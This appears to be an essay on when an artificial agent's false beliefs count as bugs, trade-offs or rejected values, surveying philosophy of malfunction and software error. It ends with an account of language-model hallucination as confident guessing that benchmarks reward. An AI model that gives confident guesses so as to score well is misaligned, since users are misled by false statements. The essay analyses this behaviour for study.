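# False beliefs that save computation, and what counts as a malfunction in an artificial agent

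## False beliefs, world-models and the three possible verdicts

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Every such system has limited hardware and usually limited time, and a false picture of the world can reduce the computation it needs. A route planner that treats a city as flat avoids spherical geometry, and the resulting error is too small for any driver to notice. A forecasting program that treats two related events as unrelated has fewer numbers to store. Both programs rely on false assumptions, but few engineers would want to repair either.

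Other false assumptions are plain mistakes, and a few are more troubling because they suggest that the agent's goals differ from the ones its designer intended. Anyone who finds an agent reasoning from a false assumption has to work out which kind it is. This problem draws on the philosophy of belief, the economics of decision-making and the engineering notion of a malfunction, which here means a failure to meet a chosen standard under the conditions that the standard covers.

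### Belief, world-model and bounded agent

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett avoided the dispute with a working definition of belief as a functional state of an organism that embodies the organism's endorsement of some state of affairs as actual. "Functional" means that the state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. They wanted the definition to suit both theorists who think of beliefs as representations stored in the head and those who think of them as dispositions to behave in certain ways.

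The definition also applies to machines if we replace "organism" with "agent". In this sense, a warehouse robot believes that a door is open if an internal state leads it to plan routes through the doorway without asking anyone to open the door. The definition does not require consciousness or language. It covers both all-or-nothing beliefs and degrees of belief, such as 90% confidence that the door is open.

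McKay and Dennett define a misbelief as a belief that departs from reality, even slightly. Someone who believes a table is exactly two metres long when it measures 2.001 metres holds a misbelief, and so does anyone who takes a scientific approximation for the exact truth. Misbeliefs are therefore far too common for falsehood alone to indicate a malfunction.

An agent's individual beliefs usually come from its world-model, the internal structure it uses to predict its surroundings and the results of its own actions. A world-model may consist of a map, a set of equations or the numerical weights of a neural network. One false rule in a world-model can produce any number of false beliefs. For example, if a robot's map puts a corridor on the wrong side of the building, every route that uses the corridor will be wrong.

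A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computing power, as does every agent that anyone can build in practice. The term comes from "bounded rationality", the idea for which the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon is best known. Simon described it in *Rationality, bounded* (2008) as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limited knowledge and computational capacity.

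### Why exact reasoning is often unaffordable

Bayes' theorem gives the standard recipe for changing one's mind in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

In words, the new probability of the hypothesis equals its old probability, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. McKay and Dennett call this the optimal procedure for revising beliefs, provided that the goal is true belief and that time and computational resources are unlimited.

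Much of the computation goes into the term P(E). To calculate it exactly, an agent has to add up the contributions of every rival hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses grows very quickly with the number of facts involved. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion (2³⁰) ways. A hundred can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, too many for any existing computer to store a separate probability for each. If the agent assumes that the hundred facts are independent, so that learning one never changes the probability of another, it needs only a hundred probabilities. This assumption is nearly always false (rain and wet roads go together, for instance), but it makes the calculation easy.

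Better engineering cannot remove the problem entirely. McKay and Dennett point out that even a perfect design process would leave limits, because no physical system can form beliefs instantaneously and no finite brain can hold a separate belief about each of the infinitely many prime numbers. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the standards that artificial intelligence researchers have proposed in response. Perfect rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) with every action, which is unrealistic in most environments. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent would eventually arrive at the best choice, possibly too late to use it. Bounded optimality takes the agent's limits into account by requiring it to run the program that does best among those its hardware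 can run.

This line of thought goes back to the 1950s. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his circumstances clearly and extensively, has stable preferences and can compute which available option is best. Simon found no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed studying choosers who simplify their model of the situation, sometimes deliberately, until it fits their computing capacity.

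Simon used chess to show how much simplification this can involve. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. A machine checking a billion variations a second would need over thirty million years to check them all. Simon instead looked for a clearly won position, picked a move that seemed to lead there, and explored the opponent's replies. When he tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. Two positions are a very small sample, and Simon called his estimate rough, but the gap is so large that precision hardly matters.

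Simon also simplified the chooser's values. In one of his examples, a person selling a house classes offers as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with a threshold of $15,000, so $16,000 and $25,000 are both just satisfactory. Simon argued that this rule can be reasonable, even though a rational seller would be expected to prefer the higher price, if offers arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. An agent can thus simplify its picture of the facts or its ranking of outcomes, and an observer who sees only the final choice may not know which it has simplified.

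### Lem's believing machines

A simplified model can be free of error. A map without footpaths misleads a walker only if he takes it to be complete and concludes that there is no way through the wood. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964; complete English translation 2013), the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem argued that all self-regulating systems treat their information as complete in this way. He called these systems homeostats. A homeostat keeps certain variables within the limits on which its existence depends, as an animal does with its body temperature. Lem argued that it has to act on incomplete and uncertain information as if the information were complete and certain, because otherwise it could not act at all. He called this way of acting "belief", and he found it in a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell as well as in scientific theories.

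Lem also held that false information sometimes works better than true information. His example is a doctor who paints a patient's warts with a neutral dye and announces with authority that they will disappear, and often they do. The doctor could not cure his own warts this way, because he knows that the dye does nothing. Lem limited the claim to processes inside the organism that the organism can already regulate. He held that false information usually leads to failure when it guides action in the outside world.

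Lem then imagined a "short circuit" in machines, in which a homeostat moving towards equilibrium reaches a permanent one through false or unverifiable information. He proposed studying this by building homeostats that start blank, program themselves and learn about their surroundings through artificial senses. The experimenters would restrict the machines' bodies but not their reasoning, and observe what metaphysical beliefs emerged. They could also vary the simulated world, making it strictly deterministic in one run and adding miracles in another. Lem expected some of the machines to come to believe they had immortal souls, partly to compensate for their physical limits and partly because a comprehensive doctrine would let them believe they already knew everything.

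This was speculation, which Lem presented as a programme for future research. His machines gain equilibrium, whereas Simon's choosers gain a problem small enough to solve. The two benefits are most alike in the machine that believes it already knows everything. It would have no reason to keep inquiring and would save the computation that further inquiry would have required, though Lem did not draw that conclusion himself.

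### The Newtonian program

McKay and Dennett supply a much simpler case, which has the advantage that anyone can calculate the error. They imagine a computer with software for solving physics problems. The software uses Newtonian mechanics, the physics of the seventeenth century, which Einstein's theory of relativity corrected in the twentieth. McKay and Dennett describe three scenarios:

1. The computer receives a problem about an apple falling from a tree on Earth, and it produces the correct solution.
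2. The computer receives the same kind of problem, but a low-level glitch disrupts the program and the solution is wrong.
3. The computer has to work out the mass of an apple that is travelling almost as fast as light. Nothing disrupts the program, which runs smoothly to the end, but its solution is wrong.

The third scenario is the interesting one because the program executes every step as its author wrote it. The original problem concerns the apple's mass, but momentum is easier to work with because physicists today usually treat mass as constant and put the relativistic correction in the momentum. For an apple of mass m and speed v, Newtonian mechanics gives a momentum of mv. Relativity gives mv / √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The program reports the Newtonian figure, which is √(1 − v²/c²) times the true momentum.

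| Speed of the apple | Fraction of true momentum reported | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (a fall of about five metres) | 1 − 0.00000000000000056 | about 6 parts in 10¹⁶ too low |
| 0.1c | 0.995 | 0.5% too low |
| 0.9c | 0.436 | 56% too low |

At 10 metres a second the error is close to the smallest that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent, since the usual number format keeps about sixteen significant digits. The "correct solution" of the first scenario is therefore very slightly wrong. At 0.9c the program uses the same false rule and returns a momentum of 27 million kilogram-metres per second for a 100-gram apple, when the correct value is about 62 million.

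The example is artificial in one respect, because the relativistic formula takes a modern computer only a few extra operations per problem, so the saving on a single apple is negligible. McKay and Dennett stipulate that the Newtonian program was "easier and cheaper" to implement. Their example has the same structure as the case of the agent that treats a hundred facts as independent, where the saving is enormous, but it does not show that exact reasoning was infeasible.

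### Bug, trade-off or rejected value

There are three possible verdicts on the program that returns 27 million, and the story so far is compatible with each of them.

The program may contain a bug, which is a mistake in design or execution that makes a machine depart from what its designer intended. The glitch in the second scenario is a bug in execution. The smooth failure at 0.9c would be a bug in design if the designer had meant the program to solve every type of physics problem but had forgotten about relativity or never heard of it. The code would run as written but would not do what the designer wanted. McKay and Dennett call this sort of limitation "culpable".

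The wrong answer may instead result from a trade-off, in which someone accepts a loss of accuracy because what it saves matters more. Suppose that the designer knew about the error, wanted a program for falling apples that needed little computation, and told users not to rely on it at high speeds. McKay and Dennett would then call the limitation "forgivable". Newtonian mechanics would be an idealisation in this program, an assumption that one uses as if it were true and drops where it fails. The designer could even add a line of code that switches to the relativistic formula above 0.1c.

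The story leaves out the quantities that determine whether the shortcut is worthwhile. Let s be the saving per problem, p the share of problems that involve speeds near that of light, and L the loss from each wrong answer. The shortcut is worthwhile when s is greater than p × L. Suppose s = 1 and L = 1,000. If one problem in 100,000 involves such speeds, the expected loss per problem is 0.01, so the shortcut is worthwhile. If one in 100 does, the expected loss is 10, so it is not.

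McKay and Dennett do not discuss a rejected value, which is a goal or weighting in the agent that its designer would reject on seeing it. Their program has no goals, so the example must be changed to produce this verdict. In the changed version, an agent chooses between the two formulas, and it has learned how to choose from a score that combines speed with accuracy. One problem in 100 involves an apple near the speed of light. The designer puts the loss from a wrong answer at 1,000, but the agent's choices fit a loss of only 10. By the agent's weighting, the expected loss from using the Newtonian formula is 0.1, well below the saving of 1, so the agent uses that formula every time. It may have an accurate model of relativity and so hold no false belief about momentum.

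A second thought experiment from Lem shows how far such a weighting can lead. He imagined a "Black Box" that regulates a country's economy and has to protect the standard of living from population growth. The machine detects that births decline where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, and it promotes the medicine by every available means. It has no information about the cause. The medicine produces a genetic mutation that reduces fertility when combined with a second mutation, which comes from a popular baldness remedy. Human advisers test the tooth medicine on animals, which do not take baldness remedies, and find nothing wrong. The machine is acting on a real correlation, but its designers would reject the side effects of the economic stability it achieves. Lem suggested that after a century these might include a short tail on every sixth child. He blamed the impossibility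 of listing in advance every outcome that the machine ought to avoid.

These verdicts call for different remedies. If the program has a bug, the designer can correct the formula. If the trade-off is sound, the designer can leave it alone or publish its limits more clearly. Correcting the physics would not fix an agent that undervalues accuracy, because it would still choose the formula that takes less computation. At 0.9c all of these programs return the same 27 million, so an examiner who has only the output cannot tell them apart and needs to find out, among other things, what the designer set out to build.

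## What the machine was designed to do

A machine can malfunction only if there is something it is supposed to do. For manufactured objects, the obvious standard is what the designer intended, and many philosophers who write about malfunction start there. They disagree about what standard applies when nobody had an intention, where a fault must lie to count as the machine's malfunction, and whether software can malfunction at all.

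### Culpable and forgivable limitations

McKay and Dennett observe that whenever an artefact fails at a task, its design is limited in some respect. A toaster cannot tell the time, but nobody would return one for that reason. They therefore classify limitations from the designer's point of view, as culpable if they are flaws and forgivable if the designer tolerated or even wanted them. They model this distinction on warranty law, under which an artefact works properly if it works as its designer intended and warranted, under the conditions the designer had in mind.

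Their main examples are two imaginary brands of watch, an expensive Bolex and a cheap Schmasio.

| Watch | Daily loss within the warranty | Daily loss that contradicts the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Bolex ($20,000) | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Schmasio | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

A Bolex that loses ten seconds a day is malfunctioning, whereas a Schmasio that loses a minute a day is working properly, even though the Bolex keeps much better time. The verdicts differ because Bolex allows much less error in its watches than Schmasio does. An owner can check a watch's accuracy against the correct time, but to find out whether it is malfunctioning, he has to compare its error with the error the maker allowed. In the same way, an agent with a nearly correct world-model may be malfunctioning while an agent with a much cruder one works as its designer intended.

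Whether a machine has malfunctioned also depends on the conditions of use. A Bolex that stops after an hour in a very hot oven has not malfunctioned in this sense, and neither has a watch that falls to pieces the day after its warranty expires. Most owners would call both watches broken, and McKay and Dennett concede that they use "malfunction" in a "rather peculiar sense". A "forgivable" limitation can still harm the user. A DVD player sold in North America will not play European discs because its makers deliberately prevented it, ostensibly to protect copyright and film distribution. This may infuriate the owner, but the player works as its designers intended.

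A pocket calculator's rounding error is a closer analogy to an artificial agent's false beliefs. Dividing 10 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3 may give 9.999999. Writing 10/3 as a decimal would take infinitely many digits, so the calculator stores 3.333333 and calculates with it as if it were exact. This saves memory but makes the final answer too low by one part in ten million. McKay and Dennett quote Dennett's earlier remark that this is a shortcoming "the designers have decided to live with". He added that such errors can be extremely destructive in larger systems where no human notices and corrects them.

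A person who sees 9.999999 on a calculator reads it as 10, but a program that checks whether the result equals 10 will find that it doesn't, and may then do something quite different. This limitation is forgivable in a calculator, but an engineer who used the same arithmetic in an unsupervised control system could be to blame for it.

### Function without a designer

Evolution has no intentions, so the watchmaker's standard does not apply directly to living things. McKay and Dennett illustrate the difficulty with the immune system, which often attacks a transplanted heart that would have saved the patient's life. The immune system has done well if its function is to attack foreign matter, but it seems to have failed if its function is to keep the body healthy. Both descriptions of its function are reasonable, and there is no designer whose intentions could settle which is correct.

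The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed settling such questions by history. On her account, an organ's proper function depends on what organs of that kind did in the past, and every proper function has a "Normal explanation" of how they did it. She capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from what is common. Transplants played no part in the evolution of the immune system, so an immune system that attacks a donor heart is functioning Normally, and the attack reflects a forgivable limitation even if it kills the patient.

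Two errors of vision show why Millikan capitalised "Normal". A short-sighted person sees a blurred world because part of the visual system has degenerated. A person with perfect eyesight sees a straight stick as bent when it stands in water, because the visual system does not calculate and correct for the bending of light at the surface. Both people receive false information, but only the short-sighted person's visual system is malfunctioning. We could not tell this by counting how often each error occurs. Short-sightedness is statistically normal in some Asian populations, where studies cited by McKay and Dennett put it at 70–90%. Conversely, very few sperm fertilise an egg, though that is their function.

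Millikan's account can also apply to artefacts, since they have histories. When someone writes a program by hand, its history and the programmer's intention usually imply the same function, because the intention explains why the program exists. If a system acquired its behaviour through training, its history can imply a different function from the one its designers intended.

Other philosophers define function without reference to history or intention. They hold that an object's function is whatever its physical capacities enable it to do. The 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* calls these views causal-role theories. The usual objection, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Peter Kroes, is that nothing could malfunction if they were true. On such a theory, a kettle that cannot boil water is not malfunctioning, because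 boiling water is not its function.

Appealing to a designer's intentions raises its own problem, which the encyclopedia illustrates with an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose a designer intends a device to add. Everything the designer has thought and done is also compatible with having meant "quus", an invented operation that agrees with addition in every case considered so far but differs in others. If the standard exists only in the designer's head, it is hard to say what makes it addition rather than quus. The encyclopedia answers that an intention shows in what people do with a definition. Someone who treats a written definition of addition as a device's specification will point to that definition to justify the claim that the device works. This does not fully resolve Kripke's puzzle, because the definition also needs interpreting, but it gives other people something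 they can check.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. Errors of conclusion arise only when people attach a meaning to the machine's output, such as a typed sentence or equation. A machine that types a false sentence has committed an error of conclusion, even if it is working as designed.

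A machine can make errors of conclusion without any fault. Turing imagined one that did nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly. His more realistic example was a machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations, as scientists do. This method is bound to produce false conclusions sometimes, however well the machine runs. He thought that people who deny that machines make mistakes have in mind "abstract machines", which are mathematical fictions that are by definition free of errors of functioning.

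A false belief is an error of conclusion, which doesn't show that the machine is faulty. The Newtonian program runs perfectly when it gives the wrong answer about the fast apple. A faulty machine can also reach a correct answer, since a glitch might change a wrong figure into the right one. Turing's two terms don't cover a machine that runs exactly as its maker built it when the maker wanted something else.

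In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classified more fully the errors that arise in designing and implementing conventional computing systems. They concluded that "malfunction", as philosophers of artefacts typically use the word, covers only one type of miscomputation. According to Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero adapted Turing's distinction into one between errors of functioning and errors of design, which "malfunction" leaves out.

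Dewhurst argues that no computer ever computes wrongly. His test case is an AND gate, a component that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Suppose that each input is either 0 volts or 1 volt and that the gate outputs 1 when the total exceeds 1.5 volts. If wear lowers that threshold to 0.5 volts, a single input of 1 volt is enough, and the component has become an OR gate. Most people would say that it now miscomputes AND. In Dewhurst's view, it has malfunctioned physically but computes OR correctly, because computing means following the rule built into a component's physical structure, and that structure has changed.

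This has the weakness that Kroes found in causal-role theories, because if a standard changes whenever the machine does, the machine can never fail to meet it. Dewhurst is more persuasive on the practical point that a programming error, a manufacturing defect and a worn component need different diagnoses and repairs, so a single word for all of them may mislead. He also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Chris Tucker, who compares a system's proper function (what it should do) with its actual function (what it does) and calls any mismatch a miscomputation. Dewhurst is willing to say that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputations. Someone who examines a faulty agent has to find the mismatch, whatever it is called.

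### Dysfunction and misfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) is the most detailed treatment of how this applies to programs. It distinguishes a type, which is a design such as a model of camera, from a token, which is one camera made to that design. It also divides malfunction into dysfunction, which is a failure to do the job properly, and misfunction, which is an unwanted side effect of doing it.

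A token dysfunctions if it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it usually starts the car but sometimes does not. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it always leaves streaks. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of its type miss as often. Dysfunction also depends on capacity. An anti-aircraft missile in perfect order may miss its target, and it is dysfunctional only if it could not have hit the target. One wrong answer from an agent is therefore weak evidence of dysfunction.

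Misfunction can affect a whole type. The authors mention a film camera that took good pictures but could overheat and burn the user, and a gas range that cooked well but scorched the floor because its makers had not fitted an adequate heat shield. A type misfunctions when three conditions hold:

1. Using tokens of the type typically produces a certain side effect.
2. The side effect gives people a reason not to use them.
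3. Comparable types with the same function, but without the side effect, are possible in principle.

The last condition explains why a car that squeals is misfunctioning while an ordinary petrol car that emits exhaust gases is not. Other cars do the same job without squealing, but any car that burns petrol pollutes. Floridi and colleagues add that this may change as clean vehicles become available at a similar price. Exhaust gases would then be an avoidable harm, and a petrol car could count as misfunctioning even though the car itself had not changed.

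The paper treats safety as a constraint on how an artefact performs its function, rather than as part of the function. Someone might object that misfunction is just dysfunction under an incomplete description. If a camera's function is to take pictures without burning anyone, then an overheating camera fails to perform it. The paper's reply is that the list of harms to avoid would never end, since a camera should also not give off smoke, make distracting noises or interfere with other appliances, among other things. The designers of Lem's economic regulator also failed because a complete list was impossible.

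The distinction also applies to false beliefs. Suppose a delivery robot's map omits flower beds, so the robot takes every parcel to the right address but drives over flowers on the way. It performs its function with a harmful side effect, and if every robot of that model has the same map, the type misfunctions. If one robot has a corrupted copy of the map and delivers parcels to the wrong houses, that robot dysfunctions.

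### One wrong answer at five levels

Floridi and colleagues divide software production into levels in order to locate faults. Their example is a short program called factorial. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 5 is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. The program returns 1 if the input is 0. For any other input n, it works out the factorial of n − 1 in the same way and multiplies the result by n.

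Now suppose that someone enters 5 and the program returns 16. Starting from 1, it adds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn instead of multiplying by them, and gets 2, 4, 7, 11 and finally 16. The mistake could have arisen at any level.

| Level | What should happen | How the program could come to return 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The document asks for the factorial of an integer | The client wants factorials, but the document asks for 1 plus the sum of the integers up to n |
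| Function definition | The designer chooses a function that satisfies the document | The document asks for factorials, but the designer chooses the sum |
| Algorithm design | The designer finds a rule that computes the function | The designer has chosen the factorial, but the rule adds at each step |
| Programming | The programmer expresses the rule in the language C | The rule is correct, but the programmer types + instead of * |
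| Physical implementation | The computer has suitable hardware and enough memory | The code is correct, but a damaged memory cell turns the stored multiplication into an addition |

An examiner can work upwards from the bottom of the table. If the same program returns 120 on another computer, the original computer's hardware is probably faulty. If it returns 16 everywhere, the examiner can compare the code with the algorithm, the algorithm with the chosen function, and the function with the specification. At each step, a document from one level is the standard for the level below. No document sits above the specification, so the only way to discover that it is wrong is to find out what the client wanted.

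McKay and Dennett would count all five faults as culpable limitations, and so as malfunctions, because the program fails to do what its designer or client intended. Floridi and his co-authors reach a more surprising conclusion.

### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues treat the compiled program as a software type and each executable copy of it as a token. They defend three theses:

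1. A software token cannot dysfunction. Hardware aside, no copy of a program can be less reliable or less effective than another copy.
2. A software token cannot misfunction by itself, because all the copies have the same design and there are no "normal" copies without the side effect.
3. A software type can misfunction only by comparison with another possible type that meets the same general description and lacks the side effect.

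To argue that tokens cannot dysfunction, they describe a program that someone wrote to calculate x × y but that calculates x + y because of a slip. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. They say that each copy of this program should be judged as an adder, that it is flawless as an adder, and that the error belongs to the person who wrote it. They conclude that Millikan was wrong to say that the members of any functional category must be capable of being defective.

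A real case supports the claim about side effects in single copies. In 2008 the makers of the online game EVE Online released an update containing a file called boot.ini, which is also the name of a file the operating system needs to start. Several thousand computers would not start after their owners installed the update. Every copy of the update contained the same mistake, so there were no healthy copies to compare with the harmful ones.

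The paper's example of a misfunctioning type is an imagined version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and indents the text. Word misfunctions compared with a rival word processor that does the same job without restarting. It would still misfunction if no such rival existed, as long as one could exist under the same requirements. According to the paper, even this may not be genuine malfunction, because one can always trace the trouble to an error in the design or the specification.

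This disagreement is partly about words. McKay and Dennett would call the accidental adder a malfunctioning multiplier, and Floridi and his co-authors call it a working adder with a bad design, but both would blame the programmer. The more substantial claim is that every failure comes from either the hardware or a design error. If that is true, software engineers bear more responsibility than the makers of other artefacts.

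De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, argue that this claim depends on two assumptions. The first, "complete control", is that the engineer uses the software to determine everything the machine does. The second, "self-containedness", is that the software is a separate unit whose behaviour depends on nothing else. De Haas and Houkes find both assumptions throughout the software engineering literature and consider both untenable. Engineers lack complete control because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. Software is not self-contained because many people and processes come between writing a program and running it, so its performance can vary, often for the worse, even when the hardware is sound and the design contains no error.

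The point about complexity is a weaker objection to the three theses than it looks. An engineer may be excused for a mistake that nobody could have found, but it is still a mistake in the design.

Self-containedness is a more serious problem. Suppose two phones have identical copies of a timetable app, which takes the local time from a file that the operating system supplies. A government abolishes summer time, and only one owner installs the updated file. The other phone now shows every departure an hour wrong. Its hardware works, the app follows its specification, and the old file was correct when issued. Yet this copy of the app is less reliable than the other, which the thesis about dysfunction rules out.

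Floridi and his co-authors have a partial answer. They consider a faulty compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and attribute the fault to the compiler's own design. One could likewise say that the app should have checked the age of the file. But if any variation in performance shows that somebody should have designed against it, then the claim that all software failure is design error is true by definition and doesn't help an examiner assess a particular case.

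The University of Washington lecture slide *Specification errors?* describes a failure of this kind in a polar lander, a spacecraft whose software had separate modules for different stages of the descent. The module for the last 40 metres relied on a variable being in a particular state when it took over, but the lander's legs had bounced and the variable was in a different state. Each module worked as specified. The slide describes it as "unclear" whether the fault lay in the specification of how the modules fitted together, the implementation, the testing or something else. It contrasts this with an easy case, in which a programmer used the wrong units although the specification was completely clear.

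De Haas (2025) writes in a brief summary of *Can't software malfunction?* that the questions of what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally have no single, clear answer. The example of the programmer who used the wrong units suggests that this is too pessimistic for small, well-documented programs, where the five levels are still a useful guide to where a fault entered. The thesis that copies cannot differ also holds in a restricted form: identical copies behave identically if everything they depend on is also identical. But if a program fails on sound hardware, it does not follow that its designer made an error.

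### Vague, disputed and rewritten intentions

Judging a machine by its designer's intention is only as reliable as the evidence of that intention, which is often poor. Petricek (2015), in *Miscomputation in Software Development*, points out that the notion of malfunction relies on a specification outside the program code, and that large software systems rarely have a full one. Even the specification of the factorial program is vague. The program is supposed to compute the factorial of "an integer", but negative integers have no factorial. If someone enters −1, the program goes on to −2, −3 and so on, never reaching 0, until the computer runs out of memory.

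Large numbers also cause trouble. C stores integers in a fixed amount of space, which saves memory and time but treats whole numbers as if there were a largest one. If the result is stored in 32 bits, the program is correct up to 12, whose factorial is 479,001,600. The factorial of 13 is 6,227,020,800, which does not fit, so the program will typically return 1,932,053,504 instead. We can't tell from the words "an integer" whether this is a trade-off or a bug. It is a trade-off if the author knew about the limit and expected nobody to need larger numbers, but a bug if the author meant the program to work for all positive integers and forgot about the limit.

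Intentions can also conflict. Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction to gaps between the function the designer intended and the purpose the user has in mind, and more than two parties may be involved. Dewhurst reports five standards of error from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini: the designer's intentions, the designer's blueprint, what the manufacturer built, the correctness of the programming and the correctness of the use. A machine can meet some of these standards and fail others. If a watch company's engineers aimed for a loss of ten seconds a day but its advertisers promised one second, a watch that loses ten seconds a day matches its blueprint but is less accurate than advertised.

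Another weakness of the warranty standard is that the maker controls it. If a company printed "may lose up to an hour a day" on every box, almost none of its watches would count as malfunctioning by that standard. Judging watches by what one can justifiably expect limits this evasion, because buyers know what other watches can do. But Floridi and his co-authors do not fully analyze "justifiably", and buyers and makers are likely to disagree about it in the cases that lead to disputes.

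The standard may also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a specification may have to change because the client has changed her mind, the money has run out, or the thing is physically or logically impossible to build. Such changes are ordinary and do little harm if they happen before anyone judges the machine, but changes made after a failure are more troublesome. In the story of the restarting word processor, the developers may have overlooked the combination of languages and indentation when writing the requirements, so their tests did not cover it either. Once a user discovers the problem, the developers fix the program, add the case to the specification and write a new test for it. Floridi and his co-authors take this to show that the error was one of design all along. Even so, the program had broken no written requirement when it failed.

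After a failure, a maker can lower the standard by listing the failure in the next manual as a known limitation. This would make a culpable limitation look forgivable, although neither the program nor the original intention had changed. The best protection is to judge the machine by documents that existed before the failure, such as specifications, test plans, advertisements and warnings to users.

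Sometimes those documents do not mention the case, but the behavior can still be a malfunction. No one writes down that a word processor should not restart in the middle of a sentence, because everyone involved would have agreed to that requirement if asked, and other word processors meet it. There is no such agreement about whether a factorial program should handle 13. To call that failure a bug or a trade-off, an examiner needs evidence of what the program's author intended before anyone tried it.

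## Which standard applies to a trained agent

An examiner can trace a fault in the factorial program because somebody chose each of its steps. To make a neural network, engineers collect data, write a training program and decide how to score the network's output. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. The finished weights function as an algorithm, but no engineer designed them and no document describes the rule they compute. When the network gives a false answer, the examiner has no intended algorithm to compare the network with.

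The examiner can also ask whether the answer served the training objective (the score that the training program improved), whether it matched what the developer has said it wanted, or whether a person relying on the system was entitled to expect something better, as courts ask in product liability cases. These standards usually give the same verdict. A language model (a program that learns to produce text from a large collection of existing text) fails all of them if it answers every question with gibberish. They give different verdicts on confident false answers, which are among the best-known faults of language models.

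### Hallucination as rewarded guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. The paper attributes them to the two stages of language model training.

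Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model to make its output resemble a large collection of text as closely as possible. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its output would not resemble the text. To score well, a model has to produce statements it has never seen, and some facts, such as birthdays (the paper's main example), follow no pattern from which it could work them out.

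Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate by using the model to sort statements. They take a mixture that is half valid statements from the training text and half random errors. They count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If m is the share of the mixture that this test sorts wrongly, then

share of output that is false ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

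Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements that pass the test and their total probability in the training text. The paper argues that δ is small after pretraining. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If m is 10% and δ is 0.01, at least 18.7% of the model's statements about birthdays will be false, even if the training text contained no errors. The paper also gives a simpler rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

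In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because the tests developers use to compare their models reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right has a higher average score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

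The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than a certain fraction t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the guess is right | Average score if a wrong answer costs nothing | Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
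|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

"I don't know" scores 0 under both schemes. A guess with a 50% chance of being right is therefore the best possible response under one scheme and a bad mistake under the other, even though the model, the question and the answer are the same.

This argument shows how a perfect test-taker would behave. It is weaker evidence about why any particular model guesses, because developers do not train models only to pass these tests. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a developer that picks models by their test scores will tend to pick the ones that guess.

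### The case for and against the training objective

The training objective is the most exact of the available standards. It exists before the failure occurs, and it assigns a definite score to every answer. It also helps developers explain the failure and find a remedy. If the scoring rewards guesses, they can change the scoring instead of looking for a fault in the weights.

Millikan's historical account of function seems to support this standard too. Training kept the weights that scored well, and if guessing helped them score well, guessing is part of their function. A language model that invents a birthday is then functioning Normally, in Millikan's sense, much as an immune system is when it attacks a transplanted heart.

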